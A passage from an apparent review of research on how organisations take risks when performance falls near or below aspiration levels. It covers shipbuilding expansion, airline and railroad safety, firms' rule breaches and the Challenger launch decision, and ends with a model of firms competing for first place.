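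Henkel (2009), in *The risk‐return paradox for strategic management*, devised a way to separate the effect of skewness from a genuine relationship and applied it to company data. On average, skewness explained the larger part of the negative relationship, leaving the rest to targets, good management and other causes. But if companies in trouble take gambles that usually fail, those gambles could themselves skew the companies' returns, and correcting for skewness might then remove some of the evidence of the behaviour that researchers are looking for.

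Ruefli (1990), in *Mean-Variance Approaches to Risk-Return Relationships in Strategy*, raised a more radical objection. The mean and variance of the same returns are arithmetically linked, because the variance equals the average squared return minus the square of the average return. Ruefli argued that nobody can verify a claim about how the two are related from the data used to calculate them, and that adding equations doesn't help. A result might hold only for the companies and years in the sample. He illustrated this with American airlines.

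Ruefli's objection rules out treating Bowman's tables as proof that poor performers choose more risk. It is weaker against a study that measures the shortfall first and a decision afterwards. *On the Relationship between Accounting Risk and Return* (2015), published 35 years after Bowman's article on the paradox, still described it as unresolved whether the relationship between average return on equity and its standard deviation is positive or negative.

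### What downside measures changed

Variance was also a poor match for what managers mean by risk. In *Measuring Organizational Downside Risk*, Miller and Reuer (1996) proposed risk measures for companies based on lower partial moments, which include the probability of shortfall, mean shortfall and target semivariance.

The choice of risk measure can change which company looks riskier. Suppose one company's return alternates between 8% and 12%, another's alternates between 16% and 24%, and both have a target of 10%. The variances are 4 and 16, so the second company is riskier by that measure. The target semivariances are 2 and 0, so the first company is riskier by that measure, because the second never falls below its target.

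The statistical objection still applies to downside measures. If a third company alternates between 10% and 14%, it has the same variance as the first but a semivariance of zero. If the spread and target stay the same, a lower mean automatically produces a larger shortfall. A negative relationship between average return and downside risk is therefore even less surprising than Bowman's, and is weaker evidence of what managers chose. Miller and Leiblein (1996), in *Corporate risk-return relations*, used both downside risk and conventional variability to test predictions from the behavioral theory of the firm.

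With either kind of measure, a company's profits may vary because its managers took risks or because its customers went bankrupt. Studying a particular decision avoids some of this confusion. Li and Vermeulen (2021), in *High Risk, Low Return (and Vice Versa)*, examined new drugs launched by Chinese pharmaceutical companies between 1991 and 2000, when the industry was moving from state control towards a market. Launching new drugs was associated with lower average profitability and more variable profits, particularly where rules were changing fast and for drugs that took longer to develop. By the time a drug was ready, the government might have cut its price or changed the rules on exclusivity.

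Li and Vermeulen used a statistical method designed to rule out low profits as the cause of the launches. Their results suggest that a risky decision can produce Bowman's pattern even if the firm has not missed a target beforehand. Managers may have looked at how much a successful drug could earn and given too little weight to the average result.

### Factory expansion in Japanese shipbuilding

Audia and Greve studied shipyard expansion, a decision that managers clearly controlled. They followed 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995, for a total of 178 firm-years (one firm-year is one company observed for one year). Expansion was risky because demand for ships fluctuated widely and the equipment was too specialised to sell easily. Hiring workers was also a lasting commitment, because the companies honoured guarantees of lifetime employment.

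Audia and Greve measured growth in the value of machinery and, separately, an index of expansion that combined machinery, other physical assets and the number of workers. They calculated each company's aspiration level from its past results, giving most of the weight to the latest year. They tested whether the response to a shortfall differed with company size, because they expected the managers of small companies to think more about survival.

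Audia and Greve found that below the aspiration level, worse results led small companies to expand less. When they measured performance by return on equity, large companies expanded more as results got worse. When they used return on assets, large companies bought more machinery as results got worse, but their overall expansion did not change significantly.

If return on equity fell 10 percentage points further below the aspiration level, the model predicts about 7% less machinery at the smallest company (538 employees) and about 31% more at the largest (78,104 employees). The effect changes direction at roughly 1,600 employees for machinery and 6,600 for overall expansion, so the study does not give a general dividing line between small and large companies. The estimate for the largest company is the least reliable because it assumes that the response changes steadily with size up to the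 top of the range.

When firms were not separated by size, the machinery data showed no significant response to a shortfall in return on equity, because the two groups' responses cancelled out. This may help explain why earlier studies conflicted. Of six that Audia and Greve reviewed, four found more risk taking as performance fell below the aspiration level and two found less.

The effect of low performance also depended on the kind of risk. In other research on shipbuilding, Greve had found that low performance increased spending on research and development but had no effect on launching innovations. A company that falls short of its target can fund research without committing itself to launching the results.

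Audia and Greve allowed for the cash each company generated and still found that small companies cut back, which suggests that the reason was not simply a shortage of cash. But cash flow is an imperfect measure of a company's ability to borrow, which also depends on its lenders. In a further analysis, expansion significantly increased the burden of interest and debt at small companies but not at large ones. This supports the idea that small companies had more to fear, but it also gives lenders a reason to refuse them.

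A shipbuilder's performance relative to its rivals had no significant effect on expansion. Audia and Greve suggest that managers saw their own yards as too different from the others for the comparison to be useful. They point to radio broadcasting, where companies are more alike and comparisons had strong effects. With only 11 companies in the study, size may also be a proxy for other differences, such as political importance or the range of other businesses a company owned.

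### Wanting to take risks and being able to

Ohad Ref and colleagues argued in *Motivation and Ability* (2024) that as a company falls further below its aspiration level, its motivation to take risks tends to grow but its ability to take them shrinks.

Suppose a company's managers want to put $20 million into risky projects after a small shortfall, when the company could finance $90 million. After a moderate shortfall they want to invest $50 million and could finance exactly that, and after a large one they want to invest $80 million but could finance only $15 million. The company would therefore take the most risk after the moderate shortfall, investing $50 million, even though its managers wanted to take the most after the large one. Ref and colleagues report this inverted U shape, with actual risk taking highest when performance is moderately below the aspiration level.

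Their experiments tested the effect of motivation alone. Participants decided what share of a company's resources to put into a risky initiative. In one experiment, 200 people with management experience each ran a company with $300,000 and a target of $315,000, $400,000, $600,000 or $800,000. Those with higher targets put a larger share at risk, although everyone had the same resources.

Ref and colleagues also varied the shortfall and the resources independently. Another 200 people made decisions for a company 10% below its target and for one 50% below. On average they put 24% of resources at risk with the smaller shortfall and 36% with the larger. The share rose from 22% to 37% for people with $900,000, and from 26% to 34% for those with $180,000. The difference between these two increases was of borderline statistical significance. The amount of resources made no significant difference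 on its own.

A third experiment asked 289 people to decide for five companies with shortfalls between $50,000 and $585,000. The average share at risk rose and then levelled off, but most individuals did not follow the average. Between the smallest shortfall and $500,000, their choices fell into these patterns:

| Response as the shortfall grew | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Risk rose and then fell | 33% |
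| Risk rose throughout | 19% |
| Risk fell and then rose | 15% |
| Risk fell throughout | 8% |
| None of these patterns | about 25% |

March and Shapira's model of shifting attention can account for the first pattern, since a manager may think first about the target and later about survival. The experimenters identified the patterns after seeing the data, so the patterns describe this sample but don't test the model.

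People disagreed even more when the company was close to failure. Based on the reported percentages, about 45% of those in the first four groups increased the share at risk in that situation and 41% reduced it. Large changes in opposite directions can therefore leave the average almost unchanged. If these proportions hold among real executives, who is in charge could matter more near failure than the size of the shortfall.

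The experiments show that a higher target can make people want to take more risk, but the money was imaginary and no board or bank could stop them. In an earlier paper on radical inventions by established companies, Eggers and Kaul argue that motivation itself is strongest moderately below the aspiration level and weakens as performance falls further. In their account, a company far below its target would not necessarily gamble if given money, whereas in that of Ref and colleagues it probably would.

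### Companies that only just miss

In *Missed It By 'That Much'*, Parker, Krause and colleagues (2026) argue that managers who just miss a target dwell on how easily they might have reached it, and then take far more risk than closing the gap requires. They draw on research into gambling, where a near miss can be especially frustrating. Most theories assume instead that risk taking depends on the size of the shortfall, so a company that narrowly misses its target should take only a little more risk than one that meets it.

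This is an early hypothesis from a conference paper, and its abstract reports no company data. The experiment with $300,000 doesn't support it. People who were $15,000 short put less at risk than those who were $100,000 short, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance. But those participants had only read about a shortfall, and people might need to live through a year of narrowly missing a target to feel the frustration that Parker and colleagues describe.

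A fixed penalty for missing a target, such as a lost bonus, can make it rational for managers to take a large risk to close a small gap. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to compare near misses with larger misses that carry the same penalty, and find out whether managers still take greater risks once the penalty has been imposed and cannot be reversed.

### What the studies show together

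Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have examined how organisations respond to performance above and below their aspiration levels.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Verver and colleagues | 263 effect sizes from 156 studies | Pooled effects from −0.106 to 0.055, depending on context and outcome |
| Kotiloglu and colleagues | 113 studies | Effects vary with the type of feedback, the action and other conditions |
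| Blettner and colleagues | 516 effect sizes from 205 studies | Average correlation of −0.076 below the aspiration level |

Verver and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Heterogeneity in the Performance Feedback – Response Relationship*, found that companies' responses to performance feedback varied with their age, their form of ownership and how turbulent their surroundings were, as well as with the choice of aspiration level and performance measure. Kotiloglu and colleagues (2021), in *Organizational responses to performance feedback*, concluded that conflicting findings make more sense once researchers distinguish between different conditions and between different actions.

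Blettner and colleagues (2023), in *Unfinished business*, had the largest sample, about 3.4 million firm-years. They found a negative correlation below the aspiration level, meaning that organisations responded more as performance fell further below it. They found no significant overall relationship above that level. Several tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only positive results, gave no sign of missing studies.

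With so much data, even a tiny effect would be statistically significant. A correlation of −0.076 means that the size of the shortfall accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in responses. If shortfalls and responses both follow a bell curve, about 52.4% of the worse-performing half of companies below their aspiration levels would respond more strongly than the median company, compared with 47.6% of the better-performing half. Knowing a particular company's shortfall would therefore help very little in predicting what it will do.

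These correlations also cover more than risk taking, because the studies count search, strategic change, and research and development as responses too. Some of these responses can be quite safe.

The small average correlation rules out a strong general tendency, but targets could still have strong effects in particular companies. If the correlation were −0.30 in half of all companies and +0.15 in the other half, the average would be −0.075. The shipbuilding study found opposite effects in small and large companies, and the experiments found them in different individuals. A correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line, so it can also be close to zero when risk taking rises and then falls.

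Researchers have been less successful at identifying those companies. Blettner and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.059 in studies that recorded executives' experience in the job and −0.110 in studies that did not. They interpret this as evidence that experience makes executives overconfident and less responsive. But they compared two groups of studies rather than experienced and inexperienced executives. The groups' results could differ for many other reasons, although checks on the studies' date, quality and design found a difference only in date.

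Above the aspiration level, they report separate average correlations of 0.087 for increases in response and −0.077 for decreases. But they had sorted the studies by whether the correlation was positive or negative, so the two averages would have had opposite signs even if chance had produced all the differences between studies.

At most, therefore, companies below their targets have a weak tendency, on average, to take more risk. That tendency is a poor basis for predicting whether a given company will take more risk after a bad year.

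### Whether researchers have the right target

Part of the weakness may come from measuring the wrong target. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, point out that most studies do not measure a company's target directly. Researchers usually calculate one from past profits and industry averages and assume that managers used something similar.

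Bromiley and Harris compared three ways of doing this. Suppose a company earned $10 million last year and earns $11 million this year, and the industry average is $14 million in both years.

| Model | Inferred target | This year's result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, with equal weights | $12 million | $1 million below |
| Separate targets | $10 million and $14 million | $1 million above its own past, $3 million below the industry |
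| Switching target | $14 million | $3 million below |

In the switching model, a company below the industry average aims for that average, while a company above it aims for 5% more than it earned last year.

The weighted average is closest to Cyert and March's original formula, but it can produce odd targets. In Greve's research, the industry average had a weight of 80%. With that weight, a company that earned $20 million in an industry averaging $14 million would have a target of $15.2 million. Managers with a long record of success seem unlikely to aim for such a fall.

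Bromiley and Harris tested how well each model explained research spending, disagreement among analysts about a company's future earnings, and serious misstatement of its accounts. They used two standard measures of fit and three ways of treating extreme values, which made 18 comparisons. Separate targets fitted best in 9, the switching model in 8 and the weighted average in 1. Further tests also favoured separate targets, though none was significant for misstated accounts, where the sample was much smaller.

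They also compared six measures of performance. Net income fitted best in 10 of 18 cases. Return on assets, which researchers usually use, never fitted best. Net income is easy for managers to manipulate and, because it isn't adjusted for company size, a poor way to compare large and small companies. But it is the focus of budgets, analysts and newspapers, so managers may care about it more than about a measure economists would prefer.

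A good fit is only indirect evidence of what managers had in mind. Bromiley and Harris tried many weights for the weighted average and kept those that best explained companies' behaviour, so they were partly inferring the target from the response they wanted to explain. The best-fitting weights also changed from one behaviour to another. If a company had a single target of this kind, there would be no obvious reason for the weights to differ between research spending and accounting.

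Random errors in the inferred target would make the relationship look weaker than it is. If only half the variation in measured shortfalls reflected real shortfalls, a true correlation of about −0.11 would appear as −0.076. If only a quarter did, the true correlation would be about −0.15, twice the measured one. Measurement error would therefore have to be extreme to reduce a strong general effect to the one found in the meta-analyses.

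A few researchers have used actual targets. Bromiley and Harris mention studies of budget targets in bank branches and internal targets at a car manufacturer. Such records show the targets head office set, even if local managers thought they were mistaken. They are harder to obtain than published accounts, and what happens in a bank branch may be a poor guide to how a chief executive decides on an acquisition.

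### What would count as causal evidence

Even with the right target, a link between shortfalls and risk may not mean that the shortfalls caused the risk. A collapse in demand can reduce profits and make every available project riskier. Taking risks can also lower profits, as happened when Chinese companies launched drugs. Accounting can create a link too, because companies usually deduct research and development spending from current profit. A company that consistently spends heavily on research will therefore tend to report lower profits, whether or not it has missed a target.

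Measuring the shortfall a year before the decision helps rule out reverse causation, but it does not control for lasting differences between companies. Comparing each company with itself over time, as Audia and Greve did in their analysis of machinery, controls for those differences but not for a change that affects both profits and risk in the same year.

Researchers could compare companies that just reached a target with those that just missed it. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference in their later decisions would be fairly strong evidence that missing the target caused it. The method fails if companies can choose which side they end up on. Bromiley and Harris cite research showing that companies adjust their accounts to report earnings above analysts' predictions. The companies just above those predictions would include many that were willing to adjust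 their accounts, and these may also differ in their attitude to other risks.

Random assignment avoids the difficulty. The experiment with a fixed $300,000 assigned targets at random, so the difference in targets caused the difference in what people put at risk. A large company could run a similar test with real money by randomly giving comparable branches slightly different budget targets. If it recorded both the projects that branch managers proposed and those that head office funded, it could distinguish the risks managers wanted to take from those they were able to take.

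## Safety limits in organisations that also have profit targets

The shipbuilders that expanded after a bad year mainly risked their own money, but an airline that saves on maintenance also puts its passengers at risk. Its managers have to watch profit and safety at the same time, and they can fall short on either or both.

If an airline treats safety as a constraint, managers may not relax the safety requirement to earn more, so missing a profit target should not affect how safely the airline flies. If it treats safety as a second target, managers can trade safety against profit, and the balance may shift from year to year. Most airlines probably do some of each. No airline can guarantee zero accidents, so a constraint has to apply to something managers control, such as how often mechanics inspect an engine. An airline can always spend more on safety than the required minimum, and managers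 have to decide how much more to spend.

The Flight Safety Foundation has advised airline managers that safety is not an airline's primary objective. It said that an airline exists to carry passengers or goods and make a profit, and that safety has a supporting role. The foundation wanted airlines to pursue these aims without harming people or property, which sounds like a constraint. But it also wanted managers to decide rationally where safety can help to meet the organisation's objectives, which leaves room for trade-offs.

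### Airline accidents near the profit target

Madsen (2013), in *Perils and profits*, examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profit was close to its target. According to his university, BYU, an accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that performance departed from the target in either direction. The airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past.

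The US National Transportation Safety Board recorded 915 accidents in those years, ranging from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. Madsen repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents and found the same result, so a few unusual crashes are unlikely to explain the pattern.

The effect is small in absolute terms. Madsen cited an estimate that a person could fly every day for about 35,000 years before dying in a crash. He told The Daily Universe that with a 7% higher risk, the figure would still be over 32,000 years (*BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk*, 2012). His estimate of the effect implies that if every airline had been 10% further from its target throughout the 18-year period, there would have been about 64 fewer accidents, many of them minor.

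Madsen's explanation is that people who know their company might narrowly miss a target tend to take a few more risks or act less carefully. He doubts that managers consciously decide to cut safety spending. Either way, a small saving matters most when the target is near. Suppose an airline's profit follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, and skipping some inspections would save $1 million.

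| Expected profit | Chance of meeting the target | Chance with the saving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million below target | 2.3% | 2.9% | 0.6 points |
| At target | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0 points |
| $20 million above target | 97.7% | 98.2% | 0.5 points |

The same saving helps an airline at its profit target about seven times as much as it helps one far below or above it. If skipping inspections adds the same danger in all three cases, managers who care about the target have the strongest reason to skip them when the airline is at its target.

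This can be reconciled with theories in which risk taking grows with the shortfall, because saving money on safety resembles gamble X from the section on measuring risk, which pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. A manager who is 1 short of a target can probably reach it with X, but one who is 5 short cannot, and would need something like gamble Y, which pays +9 with probability 0.1. So an airline far below its profit target may well take more risk, for example by opening a new route that may not make money, without flying any less safely.

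However, accident records cannot confirm the explanation, because they don't show whether airlines near their targets spent less on maintenance or hurried their crews. An airline whose profits have changed sharply may also have changed its routes, aircraft or number of flights, any of which could affect its accidents. A better test would compare how many repairs airlines postpone in the last weeks of the financial year, when managers know how close they are to the target.

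Madsen's result could explain why earlier researchers disagreed. According to BYU, they usually looked for a straight-line relationship between profits and safety, and some found that safety improved as profits rose while others found that it declined. If accidents peak at the profit target, a sample of airlines mostly below the target will show accidents rising with profit, and a sample mostly above it will show them falling.

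He suggested that regulators might watch airlines more closely when they are near their financial targets, and that managers could remind staff at those times that safety comes first. A reminder takes little effort, so it may be worthwhile even if the explanation is only partly right. Redirecting inspectors is harder to justify because the effect is so small and regulators would have to guess each airline's target.

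### Which goal comes first after an accident

*Safe or Profitable?* (Gaba and Greve, 2019) examines whether airlines sell aircraft after a hull loss, an accident that leaves an aircraft permanently unfit to fly. Replacing a model with a poor safety record is expensive because the airline usually sells at a discount and buys at a premium, so one might expect profitable airlines to do it more readily.

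In INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, Gaba and Greve report that among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after a hull loss, and those with high profits by 29%. Among airlines with worse-than-average records, the less profitable ones were 50% more likely to sell. Less profitable airlines were also more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was least favourable.

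One explanation of how airlines respond to accidents draws on March and Shapira's idea that managers near failure focus on survival. An airline that misses both its profit and safety targets has reason to fear for its future, so its managers give priority to the goal they think matters more for survival. If the airline has just lost an aircraft, that goal is safety, because a second crash could drive away its passengers. A prosperous airline can survive the scandal of a crash, so it has less need to react.

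Airlines with low profits may have sold aircraft after accidents for financial reasons, even if their managers gave no thought to safety. Selling aircraft raises cash, and an accident may leave an airline with fewer passengers to carry. Both would matter more to an airline with low profits. However, these airlines were also more likely to replace the aircraft with models considered more reliable, which supports Gaba and Greve's view because replacing aircraft uses up cash.

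Madsen counted accidents, whereas Gaba and Greve measured a response to them, so both results can be true. An airline that was lax about maintenance before a crash can still respond vigorously to it. Different people also make the decisions. Senior managers buy and sell aircraft, and they know what another accident would do to the company. Greve told INSEAD, his business school, that people further down may be less aware of how their actions affect safety, and are not responsible for the company's survival. When profits fall, they may look for savings elsewhere in the operation. Senior managers may suspect this and replace aircraft partly to compensate.

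The two studies differ on airlines in serious financial trouble. Madsen found them safer than airlines near their targets, but Gaba and Greve cite good evidence that safety records get worse when margins are low. A low margin is not quite the same as a shortfall, since an airline that always earns little may be meeting its own modest target. Still, concluding from Madsen's result that a nearly bankrupt airline is safe would mean relying on one study against several others.

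In Madsen's data, the chance of an accident varied with profit, and in Gaba and Greve's, so did the response to an accident. We would not expect either result if safety were purely a constraint. Yet both are compatible with airlines meeting every legal minimum, because airlines have a good deal of discretion over safety beyond those minimums.

### When the accident rate is itself a target

An organisation can also have an aspiration level for safety. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied the accident costs of the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They asked whether a railroad learned from its own experience or that of other railroads.

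A railroad benefited more from its own experience of operations and accidents when its accident rate was close to its aspiration level, and more from other railroads' experience when the rate was further above or below that level. Baum and Dahlin conclude that railroads refine what they already do while results are near the aspiration level, and look beyond their existing practices when results are well above or below it.

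This is fairly direct evidence that organisations treat safety as a target. One drawback is that a railroad with an ordinary accident rate has little reason to study a rare disaster on another line, even though its own record is too short to include one. But the study examined how railroads learn and doesn't show that those near their aspiration levels had more accidents.

Organisations also find it hard to learn from near misses. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) covers 64 US airlines over the same years as Madsen's earlier work. Newswise reported that the airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but tended to ignore less obvious near misses. Madsen estimated that 68% of commercial flights involve at least one potentially hazardous error. Georgetown University, where his co-authors worked,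 quoted their warning that near misses "may masquerade as success". When a flight lands safely after an error, managers can conclude either that the system works or that it nearly failed. An accident target doesn't help them decide, because the accident rate is the same either way.

### Firms that break safety rules

A conviction for breaking safety law is better evidence of neglect than an accident, which can happen to a careful company. In *Deviations from aspirational target levels and environmental and safety performance*, Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues compared 187 cases in which British manufacturers had broken environmental or safety rules with 187 firms that had not, matching each pair by industry and approximate sales. All the firms were privately owned, and 157 of the breaches concerned safety.

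The researchers calculated two targets for each firm: its average return on assets over the previous two years and the average for its industry. They concluded that the further a firm was from either target, above or below, the more likely it was to break the rules. Madsen found the opposite pattern, in which the danger was greatest at the target.

A firm below its target has an obvious motive to break rules, because ignoring a rule saves money more quickly than improving a factory. More surprisingly, in *Why “Good” Firms do Bad Things*, Mishina and colleagues (2010) found that large US manufacturers were also more likely to act illegally when they exceeded their own aspirations or outsiders' expectations.

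Wiengarten and colleagues considered two explanations. Successful managers may be overconfident and think they will not be caught, or they may fear that their success will not last and run out of legal ways to prolong it. If the second were true, firms with spare capacity, labour or stock should break the rules less often, because they have other ways to improve results. In five of six tests they did not, so the researchers favoured overconfidence. This is weak support, since failing to find one motive does not establish the other. A simpler explanation is that some of these firms may have beaten their targets because they were already breaking the rules. A conviction may come long after the neglect began, and the money saved in the meantime would raise profits.

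The pattern is also less certain than it looks. In the raw data, the correlations between a breach and the four measures of distance from a target are −0.09, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.00. The strong relationships appear only after statistical adjustments, so they depend on those adjustments being right. The researchers calculate the percentages they give for the size of the effect by multiplying the model's coefficients by a small change in return. In this type of model, that product is not a change in probability, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

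A breach in this study also means a conviction, and convictions are rare. In 2017/18 British employers reported 70,062 accidents, and courts convicted 493 firms. The authorities prosecute mainly after deaths and in cases of reckless or persistent neglect. Many of the accidents Madsen counted could result from a moment's carelessness. A company might become careless when it is close to a target and reckless only when it is far away. Both findings would then be correct, but nobody has tested this in one industry with one set of targets.

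### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The investigation of the Challenger disaster shows in detail how people inside an organisation come to accept a danger. Companies' accident records and convictions show little about this. NASA had no profit target, but it had a launch schedule. Its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had a contract worth an estimated $800 million.

Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, a primary and a backup. The designers expected no hot gas to reach either. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that when tests and flights showed damage to the seals, NASA and Thiokol raised how much damage they considered acceptable.

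| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded a primary seal by 0.053 inch | Managers left it out of the next top-level flight review |
| February 1984 | Gas eroded primary seals in two joints | Managers accepted that erosion might recur, within a calculated maximum of 0.090 inch |
| January 1985, at 53°F | Soot passed primary seals, and heat reached a backup seal for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
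| April 1985 | A primary seal eroded by 0.171 inch and never sealed; its backup eroded by 0.032 inch | Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |

The response in 1984 rested on a laboratory test in which a seal with 0.095 inch missing still held pressure, about 5% more than the calculated maximum erosion. Later tests raised the figure to 0.125 inch, and Mulloy told the Commission that this gave a margin of two and a half times. He had compared the new figure with the worst erosion yet seen in that type of joint, 0.053 inch, instead of the calculated maximum.

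The April 1985 flight far exceeded that maximum. Mulloy explained that the calculation assumed a working primary seal, and this one had never worked. A leak test before launch had missed the fault because putty in the joint held the pressure, so NASA doubled the test pressure for later flights. The damage was in a nozzle joint, but commission member Sally Ride suggested that the failure should also have cast doubt on the similar analysis for the joints between the booster's segments, the type of joint that later failed on Challenger.

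The stronger leak test also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the seals. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew of the connection and accepted it because the test showed whether a seal worked at all.

NASA's written rules required systems such as the space shuttle's booster joints to be able to survive one failure. In December 1982 NASA formally recognised that the backup seal might not work once a joint had flexed under pressure. Headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, about a week before the next launch. Two officials said in interviews that it did so to let the flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied any connection.

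The accepted level of damage behaved much like an aspiration level, which moves towards recent results. Such movement is useful for a sales target but dangerous for a safety limit. If managers accept damage up to 10% worse than the worst so far, damage can double in eight flights without exceeding the limit, even though the seals are no stronger.

Each safe landing also seemed to be evidence that the seals were good enough. On the final night Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch criteria. But if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 successes in a row would still happen 38% of the time.

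### Schedule pressure and the burden of proof

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers opposed launching with the seals below 53°F. NASA's managers replied that a seal had also let soot past on a flight at 75°F. The engineers were right about the cold, but both sides looked mainly at flights with damage, among which temperature seemed to make little difference. The Commission later included the undamaged flights, using data that existed before the launch. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals in the joints between segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones.

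Thiokol's engineers could not prove that night, however, that the rocket was unsafe to fly. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, testified to the Commission that when someone asked him to quantify his concerns, he said he had no data to do so. The contractor normally had to show that the rocket was ready to fly, but this time, he felt, the engineers had to prove that it was not. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, agreed that the roles had switched, though he noticed only days later. When the evidence is inconclusive, whoever has to prove their case loses, so reversing the usual rule allowed a launch that it would have stopped.

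Lund first recommended waiting. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the advice of Thiokol, the contractor. During a private discussion among Thiokol's staff, a senior executive asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

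It is harder to establish how much the schedule mattered. Boisjoly thought managers were under great pressure to launch. The executive who spoke to Lund said he was little affected by Mulloy's remark about having to wait until April. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy described the questioning as normal for such reviews. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that NASA had been cutting safety programmes while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights was building (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

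The way Thiokol framed its advice may have made the schedule more important. In a first call that afternoon, Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or later, which would have delayed the launch by a few hours. By the evening it was recommending a minimum temperature of 53°F, and Mulloy thought this rule might ground the shuttle until April. An organisation can more easily accept a small delay than a rule that threatens its whole schedule, even when the same evidence supports both.

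In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned his managers at Thiokol that without a timely solution to the joint problem, they might lose the contract to a competitor or lose a flight. The company therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to fix the joint over the following years. Safety and profit conflicted only over whether to fly in the meantime.

### Broken limits and redefined limits

People break a limit when they exceed it while it is in force. They redefine it when they change the number, or what the number measures, so that the same action is within the limit. A waiver is between the two, because the limit remains on paper but someone with authority allows an exception.

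Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, thought NASA was about to break a limit, because he understood that the booster was qualified only for 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy answered that this range applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald found this absurd, because such a large mass of propellant would hardly cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. He also doubted that every part had been tested down to 40°F, so the written range was a poor guide whichever temperature it referred to.

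The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known account of how organisations redefine acceptable risk in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster (Aerossurance, *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She argued that managers had followed NASA's procedures, not knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, they and the engineers reclassified unexpected damage as an acceptable risk at one review after another, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Schedule pressure affected their decisions mainly through habits of thought that people no longer noticed.

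The history of the seals fits this account well and shows a weakness in the Commission's emphasis on poor communication. The top officials had not heard of Thiokol's objections, and the Commission thought a launch highly unlikely if they had known all the facts. But headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the seals in August 1985, which described the lack of a good backup seal as critical and still concluded that it was safe to continue flying.

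Vaughan's account of how seal damage was redefined as normal explains why managers were at ease with it. The account is less convincing about the final night, because it does not explain why they overruled the people who were still worried. Boisjoly and Lund both recognised that reversing the burden of proof departed from normal practice. Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal, either. A NASA engineer had called the joint design unacceptable in 1977, before any shuttle had flown, and in July 1985 Boisjoly warned of a catastrophe and loss of life.

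The launch constraint shows how hard it can be to tell a broken limit from a redefined one. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, took the term to mean that a launch could not proceed until everyone agreed the problem was under control. Mulloy took it to mean that managers had to discuss the problem at each flight review and check that the damage was within past experience. The waivers look like violations under Russell's definition but were routine under Mulloy's. The Commission judged that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of flight safety.

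In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to record the problem as closed, although nobody had solved it. When the Commission asked Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said he rejected the request, but staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch.

Breaking a limit and gradually redefining it need different remedies. An organisation needs someone with the power to stop people from breaking a limit, and the Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the final teleconference. To prevent gradual redefinition, the organisation needs to record the original limit and the reason for it, and have someone who is not responsible for the schedule approve any change. Gene Thomas, the launch director, told the Commission that he would not have launched if the criteria had required 53°F. The launch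 constraint on the seals was already in writing, but nobody had told him about it. AI developers that revise their own safety policies also need a record of the original limits and independent approval of changes.

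## When the target is a rival

A rank target is defined by position among rivals, such as being first. If a company needs to earn more than any competitor, $12 million may be enough one year and too little the next, depending on what the others earn. If it just needs to earn $12 million, it can succeed whatever they do.

Cyert and March's formula also includes competitors' results in the aspiration level, but only as the previous year's average, which managers know when they plan. Managers with a rank target don't learn what result they had to beat until the contest is over. Their rivals can also react, so a choice that works for one firm may stop working when all the firms make it.

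### Ten firms competing for first place

Suppose ten firms each draw a result from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and only the highest result wins. Each firm has a 10% chance. One firm then doubles its standard deviation to 2 and keeps the same mean. If it lands *z* of its new standard deviations above the mean, its result is 2*z*, which beats all nine rivals with probability Φ(2*z*)⁹. Averaging over the distribution of *z* gives the firm about a 24% chance of winning and leaves each of the others with about 8.5%.

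Because the bell curve is symmetric, the firm's chance of finishing last rises by the same amount. The table also shows the effect of halving the firm's standard deviation instead.

| Firm's standard deviation | Finishes first | Finishes second to ninth | Finishes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 95% | 2% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 24% | 52% | 24% |

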